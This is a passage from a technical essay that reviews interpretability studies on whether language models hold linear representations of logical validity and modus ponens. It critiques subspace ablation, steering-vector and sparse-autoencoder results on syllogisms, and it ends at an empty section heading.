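Since 2025, several research groups have used linear tools to search for logic inside language models, and each found a direction or small subspace that matters. Most of their experiments had a model judge whether an argument is valid. A model about to answer "valid" must represent that answer somewhere, however it reached it. A direction for validity could therefore represent the model's answer rather than any logical rule.

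### The smallest subspace that preserves the answer

The most detailed experiment is that of Kean and Boix-Adsera. Kean had earlier worked on a network in the human brain that responds to formal reasoning and not to other tasks, and the two researchers wanted to know whether language models have anything comparable. Their method searches a layer for the smallest subspace that is sufficient for a task. It uses the counterpart of the ablation formula given earlier, keeping the subspace and removing everything else:

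h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

At rank 2, only two of the 4,096 dimensions of a Qwen3-8B activation can vary from text to text. The rest are fixed at their average values over neutral text. Kean and Boix-Adsera apply this restriction at every token and let the remaining layers run normally.

To find U, they froze the model's weights and adjusted U by gradient descent until the model with reduced activations gave nearly the same answer probabilities as the intact model. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The search did not use the correct answers, so the subspace preserves the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. They repeated the search at 15 depths in each model and at several ranks. For the ablation test, they removed the subspace the search had already found.

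Their test set combines two vocabularies, 48 contents, 14 families of templates and eight argument forms, which makes 10,752 items. They dropped 32 in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, leaving 10,720. The eight forms are the usual four, each with a positive and a negated consequent ("then it is yellow" and "then it is not yellow"). Each combination of validity and polarity has 2,680 items, so a "not" in the conditional does not predict the answer. The templates vary widely in wording. Some use "whenever" or "all trains are bolts" instead of "if", one is about subsets, and one is half symbolic ("if P then W"). The prompt always asked for 1 if the argument was valid and 2 if it was not.

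In Qwen3-8B a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 was enough, and in Gemma-4-12B a single dimension at layer 21 was enough. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on three test sets was 97 to 99 per cent with the models intact, 96 to 99 per cent with only the subspace left, and 50 or 51 per cent, which is chance, with the subspace removed. One test set had new contents, one had three template families that the search had never used, and one had pronounceable nonsense words in place of English ones. The search had used only English words, so the subspace does not depend on what the arguments are about.

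The control tasks showed the opposite pattern. They included recalling which of two words had appeared in a list, answering factual questions from the benchmark MMLU, naming the ink colour of a colour word, and multiplying one-digit numbers. Removing the logic subspace left performance on these tasks largely intact and barely changed how the models continued a Wikipedia passage. Keeping only the subspace reduced performance on them to chance or below and made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text.

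Most of these tasks use the answers 1 and 2, so the subspace might hold only the choice between two digits. To test this, Kean and Boix-Adsera put the same MMLU questions to the models with the labels A and B. The intact models scored within 0.6 percentage points of their results with 1 and 2. At the last layer examined in Qwen3-8B, removing the logic subspace cut accuracy on the 1/2 version to zero but did not reduce it on the A/B version, so at that depth the subspace does control the output of the digits. At layer 22 it does not, because the models could still answer factual questions with 1 and 2 after it was removed. But the logic questions always came with the same instruction and the same two labels, so the experiment does not show whether the subspace holds anything when a prompt does not ask for a verdict.

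PrOntoQA, a set of deduction puzzles with invented categories, did not fit the pattern. One puzzle states that all blints are snicks and that Hannah is a blint, and asks whether Hannah is a snick. The true answers take one to three steps of what is effectively modus ponens, and some of the false ones require the model to avoid affirming the consequent. Keeping the subspace and removing it both affected performance. The subspace therefore seems to matter without being sufficient, as one would expect if it held the result of judging a short argument rather than the means of carrying out an inference. The evidence is weak for Qwen3-8B, which solves only 73.6 per cent of the puzzles without intervention, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Gemma-4-12B solves 98.9 per cent.

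### Where modus ponens and modus tollens lie

Kean and Boix-Adsera also plotted the activations inside the rank-2 subspace. In Qwen3-8B, a straight line separates valid arguments from invalid ones. In Gemma-4-12B, the points instead cluster by argument form, so modus ponens and modus tollens lie in different places although both are valid.

Gemma's clusters are the closest thing in the study to a representation of modus ponens itself. But a single dimension at about the same depth was enough to preserve Gemma's answers, so the model does not need both dimensions to answer. The distinction between modus ponens and modus tollens may be a by-product of the computation. The study did not test whether this distinction affects the output, which would require moving an activation from the modus ponens cluster to the modus tollens cluster and seeing what changes.

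The layer-by-layer probes support the same conclusion. By the same layers, they could almost perfectly decode both validity and the two simpler facts on which it depends. These activations resemble the tetrahedron described earlier, in which a plane can separate any corner from the others. A linear probe for modus ponens alone should therefore work in these layers, although Kean and Boix-Adsera report none. Such a probe would show only that the model's activations distinguish this pattern from others.

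A low-rank encoding can still be non-linear, because the layers that receive the reduced activation are non-linear. For example, the valid arguments could lie between the two fallacies along a single dimension, where no threshold can isolate them, and later layers could still work out the right answer. The plot rules this out for Qwen3-8B. It is less clear for Gemma-4-12B, where the one-dimensional subspace works at layer 21, three layers before the probes become almost perfect. This weakly suggests a non-linear encoding, but a simpler explanation is that the subspace covers every token, so later layers can combine evidence from several positions, while a probe normally reads only one activation.

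### Validity and plausibility

People are more likely to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, and language models share this bias, which psychologists call a content effect. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for its cause in the models' activations. They studied ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms, such as "All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines." The set covers all 64 combinations of premises in classical syllogistic logic, and half the conclusions are true and half are false. When they answered without reasoning first, two of the models had the following accuracy, in per cent.

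| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5 | 90.8 |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0 | 97.1 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the content effect by comparing a model's accuracy on arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions. For valid arguments, they subtracted the accuracy with implausible conclusions from the accuracy with plausible ones. They did the reverse for invalid arguments and averaged the two differences. The result is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if the model's answers depend only on plausibility. It was 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.213 for Qwen3-14B.

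For each layer, they then built a validity vector by difference-in-means. They averaged the activations at the last token before the answer, separately for arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, and subtracted one average from the other. They built a plausibility vector the same way from a task in which the model judged single statements true or false. To test each vector, they added it when the model was about to give the negative answer, subtracted it when the model was about to give the positive one, and counted how often the answer flipped. In Qwen2.5-32B, the flip rate for both vectors was near zero in early layers and close to 100 per cent in late ones.

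The high flip rate is weaker evidence than it seems because the groups are based on the model's own answers, not the correct ones. Adding the vector to an activation equal to the average of the "invalid" group gives exactly the average of the "valid" group, so the model should then answer "valid". Success in late layers therefore shows that the answer lies along a single direction shortly before the model gives it, but not how the model reached that answer.

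Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The validity and plausibility vectors had an average similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the model and prompt. The validity vector had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13 with a vector for whether one term is broader than another, which Bertolazzi and colleagues built from the same words. Its similarity with a vector for harmless versus harmful requests was −0.12 to −0.17. This is evidence that the validity and plausibility vectors don't merely share a direction for approving answers, because "harmless" is also approving but its vector points slightly the other way.

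In some late layers, plausibility vectors could also flip judgments of validity, and validity vectors could flip judgments of plausibility. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity between the two vectors was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. Similarity cannot fully explain the effect, however, because when the models reasoned in writing before answering, it fell to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, while across the models the vectors remained about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises.

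To reduce the bias, they subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task and added 1.5 times the difference during validity judgments. At layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and raised accuracy only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. At layer 26 of Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The reported accuracy for that model rose from 86.5 to 96.7 per cent, but 96.7 is also the figure for written reasoning, so it may be a copying error. The debiasing vector moves the activation from "is this true?" towards "does this follow?", not from invalid to valid. Its success suggests that the models were partly answering the wrong question, but it does not show how they handle a particular rule.

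### Steering vectors that shift the threshold

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, addressed the same bias with a different vector. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling logical schemes with nouns from the lexical database WordNet, and studied eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Linear probes decoded validity most accurately about three quarters of the way through the layers. At that depth, they took the average last-token activation for arguments the model had judged correctly, subtracted the average for those it had judged wrongly, and added the resulting vector with a strength α between −3 and 3.

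The best steering strength (α) raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58.2 to 73.6 per cent and cut its content effect from 44.0 to 6.4 percentage points. Other models gained less, and for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B no strength improved on the unsteered model. This is because a negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, while a positive α improved accuracy on invalid ones. Although the vector came from the contrast between correct and incorrect answers, it mainly changed how readily the model says "valid".

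This is expected from a linear readout. If the answer depends on whether w · h + b is positive, adding a vector αv to every activation h changes that sum by α(w · v) in every case, which is equivalent to changing the threshold b. This helps a model that gives one answer too often, but it cannot increase the gap between valid and invalid arguments, because both groups move by the same amount.

Valentino and colleagues therefore let the sign of α depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, stores the activations of labelled training arguments, finds those most similar to the new argument's activation, and steers towards their majority label. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent. But an external classifier trained on correct labels determines whether the argument is valid, and the vector only makes the model output that result. The gain shows that the activations of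 Llama 3.2 3B contained information about validity that its answers did not fully reflect. A simpler version, which compares the activation with one average vector for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments, reached only 81.0 per cent on the same model. On Qwen2.5 3B, both versions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) later replaced the fixed vector with a learned map in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They paired each syllogism about flowers or dolphins with a skeleton such as "All X need Y". The skeleton has no plausible or implausible content, so they used the model's activations on it as a template for reasoning from form alone. They then trained small neural networks, called Abstractors, to predict the skeleton's activation from that of the ordinary argument. When the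 model reads a new argument, the method blends the predicted activation into several middle layers, with a weight that grows towards the end of the text.

They trained the Abstractors on English syllogisms with six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and scored them by accuracy multiplied by one minus the belief bias. Belief bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict.

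| Test language | Unsteered score | Score with Abstractors |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

The networks transferred to other languages although they were trained only on English arguments, so whatever they respond to in the activations must be largely the same in Chinese and English. Maraia and colleagues conclude that the models encode logical structure in a subspace that generalizes across languages.

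The Abstractor may only estimate an argument's validity and produce an activation that leads to the right answer. For each argument, it learned to approach the activation of a skeleton with the same validity and avoid that of a skeleton with the opposite validity. If the model had misjudged the matching skeleton, the training procedure substituted another of the same form or, failing that, any similar one with the same validity. The targets therefore reflect the correct verdict. The English results favour this interpretation, since the steered models were 1.04 to 1.17 times as accurate on ordinary syllogisms as the unsteered models were on the skeletons themselves. A network trained on correct verdicts can surpass the model's own abstract reasoning, whereas one that only translated arguments into that reasoning normally should not.

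The Abstractors are also non-linear, so their success is not evidence that a single direction encodes validity. Their success does not show that the encoding is curved either, because the results do not rule out a linear map that performs as well.

### Subspaces shared between notations

These experiments all concern the verdict on an argument. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, looked for something closer to a general concept of a rule, which a model would use in prose, mathematics and code. They wrote 324 short texts, three for each of 18 reasoning concepts in each of six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. The concepts include modus ponens and one they call the contrapositive, which has the form of modus tollens. In English, the modus ponens example states that if it rains the ground is wet, that it rains, and that the ground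 is therefore wet. In mathematical notation it is P → Q, P ⊢ Q.

Yuan and Su ran the texts through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and took the activation at the last token. For each concept they averaged the activations over all notations and examples, which left 18 points per layer. They kept the ten directions along which these points varied most. In this subspace, a linear classifier trained on one notation identified the concept in another with 53 to 72 per cent accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 33 to 60 per cent for the full activations and 5.6 per cent for guessing. Any 18 points can span at most 17 dimensions, so a subspace of ten is not much of a reduction, although Yuan and Su call the structure low-dimensional.

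Yuan and Su also tested the subspace by replacing its ten dimensions in one text with those from the same concept in another notation, then checking how many of the ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. Between 90 and 96 per cent did, against 44 to 56 per cent after replacing the whole activation. However, replacing ten random directions preserved about 99 per cent. A high score means that the patch changed little, which can happen because two notations store the same thing in those dimensions or because the dimensions hardly affect the output. The dimensions do have some effect, since removing the subspace altogether changed the output somewhat. Yuan and Su patched only between versions of the same concept. A patch from modus ponens into modus tollens would be a better test, because the output ought to change in a predictable way.

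The study has two further weaknesses as evidence about modus ponens. The Python text defines a function called "modus_ponens" and the structured text names the rule as "MP", so the name may help to identify the concept in those versions. The study also reports no separate result for modus ponens, only averages over all concepts or over the four logical ones. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe that seems to detect a kind of reasoning may be detecting the format of the task instead.

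The results on code count against a fully general concept of modus ponens. When Yuan and Su moved the entire activation from an English text into its mathematical version, 65 to 73 per cent of the top ten tokens remained, compared with only 16 to 22 per cent when they moved it into the Python version. A model with a single element for modus ponens in all notations might still show this gap, because the other dimensions also differ. But the evidence for such an element is weakest in code, where a rule of inference appears as a procedure to run.

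Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, paired proofs in ordinary language with symbolic versions of the same proofs. One pair shows, in prose and in formulas, that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird and all birds can fly. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the words of each proof. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in two sets of data along which paired items vary together, to extract a 32-dimensional subspace. While a model wrote out its reasoning, they strengthened the part of each activation that lay in this subspace.

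Steering raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 percentage points in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. Adding three worked examples to the prompt often helped more. On one set of three-step puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 51.4 to 55.6 per cent with steering and to 66.4 per cent with examples.

The method selects everything that two versions of a proof have in common, which includes their subject (Tweety, in the example) as well as their logic. Fang and colleagues report that the subspace encodes meaning as well as logical structure, and that steering makes the models use more connectives such as "since" and "so". The subspace evidently helps models to reason, but it encodes too much else to count as a representation of modus ponens.

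### A verdict or a rule

The best evidence that the logic subspace in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B holds a verdict is how its size changes with depth. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that the smallest sufficient rank falls sharply from early to middle layers. At any layer, the subspace must contain whatever the remaining layers still need. In the early layers, this includes the words of the argument, the position of any "not", and the clauses that the second premise and the conclusion repeat. After the model has computed the answer, the subspace only needs to contain that answer.

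Any question with two possible answers should produce such a fall in dimension. By the formula for the next word, the odds between "1" and "2" at the last layer depend on a single direction, γ("1") − γ("2"), whatever the question is about. A subspace of one or two dimensions is therefore not a sign that logic is simple or that the model stores it compactly. The layer where the collapse occurs is specific to logic. When only the two-dimensional logic subspace was kept, Qwen3-8B could judge arguments from layer 22, but it could tell sentences from strings of nonsense words only from layer 26 and recall words from a list only from layer 30, when the subspace had presumably merged with the common output channel.

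The experiment also suggests where the model applies the rule. When Kean and Boix-Adsera keep only two dimensions at layer 22, each token retains two numbers that can vary. Later layers then have almost no information about which cube or desk the argument concerns, so they can hardly check whether its second premise repeats the antecedent. The model must have done most of that matching before layer 22, in layers where the search needed more dimensions. The subspace in those layers also has to carry the argument's content, so its existence is weak evidence about the form in which the model represents the rule, if it represents it at all.

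The ranks in the earlier layers are also less certain, because each is only the smallest that the search found. From layer 6 of Qwen3-8B onwards, a single entry of the activation accounts for 99.98 per cent of the variance, and this made the search stall between layers 6 and 14. Fixing two such entries inside the subspace in advance reduced the KL divergence at layer 6 from about 0.67, roughly what a model that answers at random would have, to 0.0034. Without this correction, the failed search would have made the tested ranks look too small.

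A verdict direction gives some evidence about logic. Its dissociation from factual questions shows that Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B represent "this follows" differently from other correct answers, at least in the middle layers. The verdict was also right 97 per cent of the time on nonsense words, so the models must apply some process that respects the form of the argument. The objection is that the direction reflects the result of that process and doesn't show where in the model it happens.

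Evidence from sentences a model accepts as true fits this division between result and rule. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) examined directions that probes use to rate sentences as more or less likely to be true. In four language models, moving a premise along such a direction also partly moved a related conclusion. For the wedding argument, this would mean that the model stores Mary's presence and Sue's along a truth direction, and the rule lies in the step from the first to the second. Context that should have been irrelevant also shifted the sentences considerably, so the dependence was not purely logical.

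Attempts to find a fixed direction for the inference step have been less successful in ordinary models. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) compares the representation of a chain of reasoning with the sum of the representations of its earlier part and its latest step. If adding a step always had the same linear effect, the differences between the two would point the same way. They largely did in an encoder trained to capture logical structure, with an alignment score of 0.910, but the score was 0.363 in a language model's own final-layer activations. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that shared logical form appears in how activations change between steps, not in the activations themselves.

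### Transfer between argument forms

A researcher could also train a linear probe on some argument forms and test it on others. Suppose the probe is trained only on modus ponens and affirming the consequent. In these forms, the labels "valid" and "the second premise concerns the antecedent" always match, so the probe could learn either property. The two properties give opposite labels on the remaining test forms, modus tollens and denying the antecedent.

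| What the probe has learned | Modus tollens | Denying the antecedent | Accuracy on the new forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Valid | Invalid | 100% |
| Concerns the antecedent | Invalid | Valid | 0% |

The result depends on how strongly the activations represent each of the two properties relative to the other. Suppose an activation has coordinates a, s and c × (a × s), where a and s are the codes used earlier and c is the strength of the validity coordinate. The difference between modus ponens (1, 1, c) and affirming the consequent (−1, 1, −c) is (2, 0, 2c), so a probe built from it weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 : 0 : c. Its score is c² − 1 for modus tollens and 1 − c² for denying the antecedent. The probe therefore classifies every new argument correctly if c is greater than 1 and incorrectly if c is less than 1.

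A successful transfer would therefore show that validity stands out more than the simpler property, and that the probe had not relied on features specific to one fallacy. A failure would show only that validity's direction is weaker than the simpler property's, not that validity has no direction. Sam Marks's experiments on exclusive ors suggest that validity's direction is likely to be weaker, since activations there varied much more along basic features than along their combinations. A researcher could reduce the ambiguity by first estimating the direction for "concerns the antecedent" from all four forms, without using validity labels, and removing it. The probe should then transfer if validity has a usable direction of its own, even a weak one.

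Even if a validity direction transferred perfectly, it would be evidence only that the model represents whether an argument is valid, not that it represents modus ponens, because the direction treats modus ponens and modus tollens alike. A test for the rule would have to check whether the subspace involved in judging arguments is also needed for drawing conclusions. One could find the subspace while the model rates arguments as valid or invalid, remove it while the model reads "If Mary was at the wedding, Sue was there" and "Mary was at the wedding," and see whether the model can still answer that Sue was there.

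No published study appears to have trained on one argument form and tested on another. Kean and Boix-Adsera held out contents, templates and vocabulary, but every template family contains all the argument forms. Maraia and colleagues balanced their training and test sets by validity but did not reserve any logical form for the test. Work on a related property shows that the design is feasible. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a linear probe for the direction of cause and effect, trained on 160 questions about familiar things, scored between 0.844 and 0.913 on another dataset with nonsense entities. That test changed the vocabulary and the dataset, and a test of validity would also have to change the argument form.

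The closest test comes from Valentino and colleagues, who applied the steering vectors from their syllogisms to two other reasoning tasks, PrOntoQA and Rulebreakers. Rulebreakers tests whether models notice when a formally correct inference conflicts with the facts. Accuracy changed as follows, in per cent.

| Model | PrOntoQA, unsteered | PrOntoQA, steered | Rulebreakers, unsteered | Rulebreakers, steered |
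|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 | 53.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 | 52.2 | 92.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

The PrOntoQA results included two small gains and a loss of ten points, and no model improved on Rulebreakers. Valentino and colleagues describe this as partial generalization. But a vector that mostly shifts the threshold for answering "valid" would produce similar results, because it would help or hurt depending on each model's existing bias on the new task.

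Circuit studies have reported more generality. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mechanisms that recur across categories of rules in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, on short symbolic prompts with one or two steps. These mechanisms are part of how the models process a problem, and they could recur even if no direction in the activations represented any of the rules.

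## Whether linear "reasoning" features track surface cues

The validity experiments compared short arguments that differed mainly in form. Other researchers have looked for features of reasoning in general by comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that do not. The two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, layout and subject, so a feature that separates them may respond to any of these.

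### How researchers find a "reasoning" feature

The simplest method is difference-in-means, here between a set of reasoning texts and a set of other texts. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, the resulting vector is

r = Σᵢ (average xᵢ in reasoning texts − average xᵢ in other texts) Wᵢ

Every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets contributes to r. If "therefore" is more common in the reasoning texts, the direction for that word becomes part of r, and the calculation does not distinguish it from a direction for the reasoning itself.

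A sparse autoencoder should make this easier, because it splits activations into separate features first. Its encoder turns an activation h into z = ReLU(Eh + b), a list of tens of thousands of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as Dz + c. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most entries of z to zero for any given text. Each column of D is a feature direction. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to pick out the "reasoning" features afterwards, usually by running both sets of texts through the autoencoder and keeping the features that are much more active on the reasoning set.

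### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied difference-in-means to questions that need reasoning, such as a sum, and questions that need recall, such as the capital of the United States. GPT-4o scored each question in the MMLU-Pro benchmark from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it needed, and they split the questions at 0.5. The reasoning set also included school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and a multilingual version of them. The recall set also included factual questions (PopQA) and Chinese humanities questions.

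In four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vector separated reasoning questions from recall questions. A question's position along the vector had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's score of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Hong and colleagues then added the vector on reasoning questions and subtracted it on recall questions. Accuracy changed as follows, in per cent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | PopQA |
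|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Most of the gains are small, and the experimenters used each dataset's known category to choose the vector's sign. Hong and colleagues argue that the direction is not a lexical pattern because it works across question formats, subjects and languages. This rules out English words such as "therefore" as the whole explanation, but the direction could still be tracking a cue such as the presence of quantities, which arithmetic problems contain in every language. Their best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that reuses GSM8K problems with different numbers. Suppressing the direction reduced accuracy more on the altered problems than on the originals,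 which is expected if the models had partly memorised the originals and needed the direction for the rest.

The direction does not represent modus ponens. Questions that involve modus ponens and questions that involve affirming the consequent would both count as needing reasoning, so the contrast between the two datasets cannot distinguish the two inferences.

### Vectors for deduction, induction and abduction

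Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a separate direction for each of three types of reasoning. Deduction draws a conclusion that must follow, induction generalises from cases, and abduction picks the best explanation. For each type, they used one dataset and wrote a strong prompt, meant to help the model, and a weak one, meant to make it fail. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the strong prompt and wrongly with the weak one. They then averaged the activations over all generated tokens and trained a linear probe to tell success from failure. They used the probe's weights as the steering vector.

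The deductive vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on deduction questions from 48.95 to 55.22 per cent. It raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by half a point and GPT-OSS-20B's by one and a half. Wang and Lei also refined the vectors so that each could draw on the other two, which added between 0.8 and 1.7 points on deduction. Their accuracy figures exclude unfinished answers, so a vector could also change the score by changing which answers the model finishes.

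Wang and Lei found that the vectors for the three types of reasoning were almost perpendicular, and concluded that models represent the types separately. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, and each vector came from a different dataset with its own prompts. A transfer test also counts against the conclusion. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.3 per cent unsteered, 78.3 with the deductive vector, 77.8 with the inductive one and 78.2 with the abductive one. If the vectors represented distinct skills, they should not all help about equally with arithmetic.

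Wang and Lei also measured which words each vector makes more likely. The deductive vector favoured connectives such as "therefore" and "since", and the abductive one favoured phrases such as "more plausible". They take this as evidence that the vectors encode the corresponding kinds of reasoning, but vectors that encoded a style of writing would have the same effect. The deductive vector also does not isolate modus ponens, because it contrasts success with failure on a mixture of deductive problems.

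### Rules made of features that occur together

The description closest to modus ponens comes from Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Soundness-Aware Level*, who treat a model's internals as a collection of if–then rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on each of seven base models, using the models' own answers to 128,000 mathematics questions. A rule states that when certain premise features P are active, a conclusion feature Q tends to be active too. They estimated its probability by counting:

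p(Q | P) = (count(P, Q) + β) / (count(P) + 2β)

The constant β keeps rare rules from looking certain. DeepSeek-R1 then read descriptions of the features and labelled each rule as strict, plausible or noise. The soundness-aware level measures how differently a model's probabilities are distributed across these three groups, and it is zero if the distributions are identical. The level was 0.201 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.058 for Llama-3.1-8B.

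The measure predicts how well a base model will do at mathematics after reinforcement learning. A formula fitted to the other models predicted a left-out model's error rate with an R² of 0.87. That is a strong result for seven models, but ranking them by the base model's accuracy on MATH500, an ordinary mathematics benchmark, worked at least as well.

One strict rule, with a probability of 0.98, is that the symbol "≡" and a variable named "a" lead to an algebraic equation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even the strictest rules are reliable associations and not theorems of logic, and they did not intervene on any feature. As written, their counting formula requires only one of the premise features to be active, while the rule requires all of them, though this may be a notation error. The resemblance to modus ponens comes from how they write the rules. A model can learn that "≡" tends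 to precede equations in mathematical text without any feature representing the step from "if P then Q" and P to Q.

### Inserting words and rewriting arguments

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning features directly in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They first give a reason to expect problems. Suppose an activation consists of a verbal cue, which always lies along one direction, and a reasoning component, which varies from text to text and spreads over many directions. If all the directions are perpendicular, the penalty λ shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets those below λ/2 to zero.

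For example, suppose the cue has strength 1 and the reasoning component has a total length of about 1, spread over 100 directions so that each coordinate is around 0.1. With λ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3. The cue survives at strength 0.7, while Ma and colleagues' bound implies that less than 0.3 per cent of the reasoning component's squared length survives. The autoencoder's features would capture the word "wait" and almost nothing of the reflection that follows it.

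They tested this on 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using 1,000 texts from each collection, cut into pieces of 64 tokens. For each combination they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active, counting small effects and taking the strongest result from several ways of inserting words. In the combinations in the main results, 23 to 66 per cent of the features showed a large effect.

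For the features that did not react to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had the model Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and write counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. Others were paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but left the feature almost inactive. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature. None of the 248 features examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

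The count of zero depends partly on how strict the test is. A feature fails if a capable model can find a few exceptions in ten rounds, and many features that researchers accept for simpler concepts might fail too. Running the same procedure on those features would show how much of the result is specific to reasoning. The word-insertion results are more robust, because they show that a few words are enough to activate many of the "reasoning" features.

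Ma and colleagues also strengthened the top three features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. Accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell or stayed the same. They treat this as a minor check, since strengthening a feature can change a score through effects unrelated to reasoning.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, found a similar mixture of reasoning and form in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. They suppressed the three features with the greatest total activation during the chain of thought, and the model consistently became worse at formatting equations and putting its final answer in a box. Suppressing one of the features also made the text longer and more repetitive. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting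 share representations. But ranking features by total activation favours those that are active in nearly all mathematical text, so these three may simply track how such text looks.

### Perfect accuracy from the source of the questions

Sahoo and colleagues show that a linear probe can seem to detect types of reasoning when it is detecting which dataset a question came from. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 deductive questions from LogiQA, 250 inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive ones from αNLI. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. Each type came from a single dataset, so a probe for the dataset had the same labels and necessarily reached 100 per cent too.

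Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever could be predicted from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

The drop doesn't support this conclusion, because the procedure would have produced it whatever the model represents. Removing the effect of the dataset amounts to subtracting from each activation the average for its dataset. All three groups then have the same average, so the best logistic regression gives every entry a weight of zero. The same procedure would reduce a probe that tells cats from dogs to chance. Sahoo and colleagues concede that it may remove signal, and they suggest that future work remove only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

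The study therefore shows that such a design cannot separate reasoning from format. This is still a serious problem for Wang and Lei's vectors, because they also used a different dataset for each type. The remedy is to compare arguments within one dataset and under one instruction, as Kean and Boix-Adsera did for the logic subspace.

The steering experiment of Sahoo and colleagues includes a control that more studies could adopt, a comparison with random vectors. When they added the vector pointing from one type of reasoning to another, the model correctly answered 40.0 per cent of the questions it had previously got wrong. Adding 20 random vectors of the same length, one at a time, gave 31.7 per cent on average. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the real vector, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from disturbing the model in any direction.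 But the test used at most 15 questions, too few to exclude a moderate effect.

### Steering towards correct reasoning

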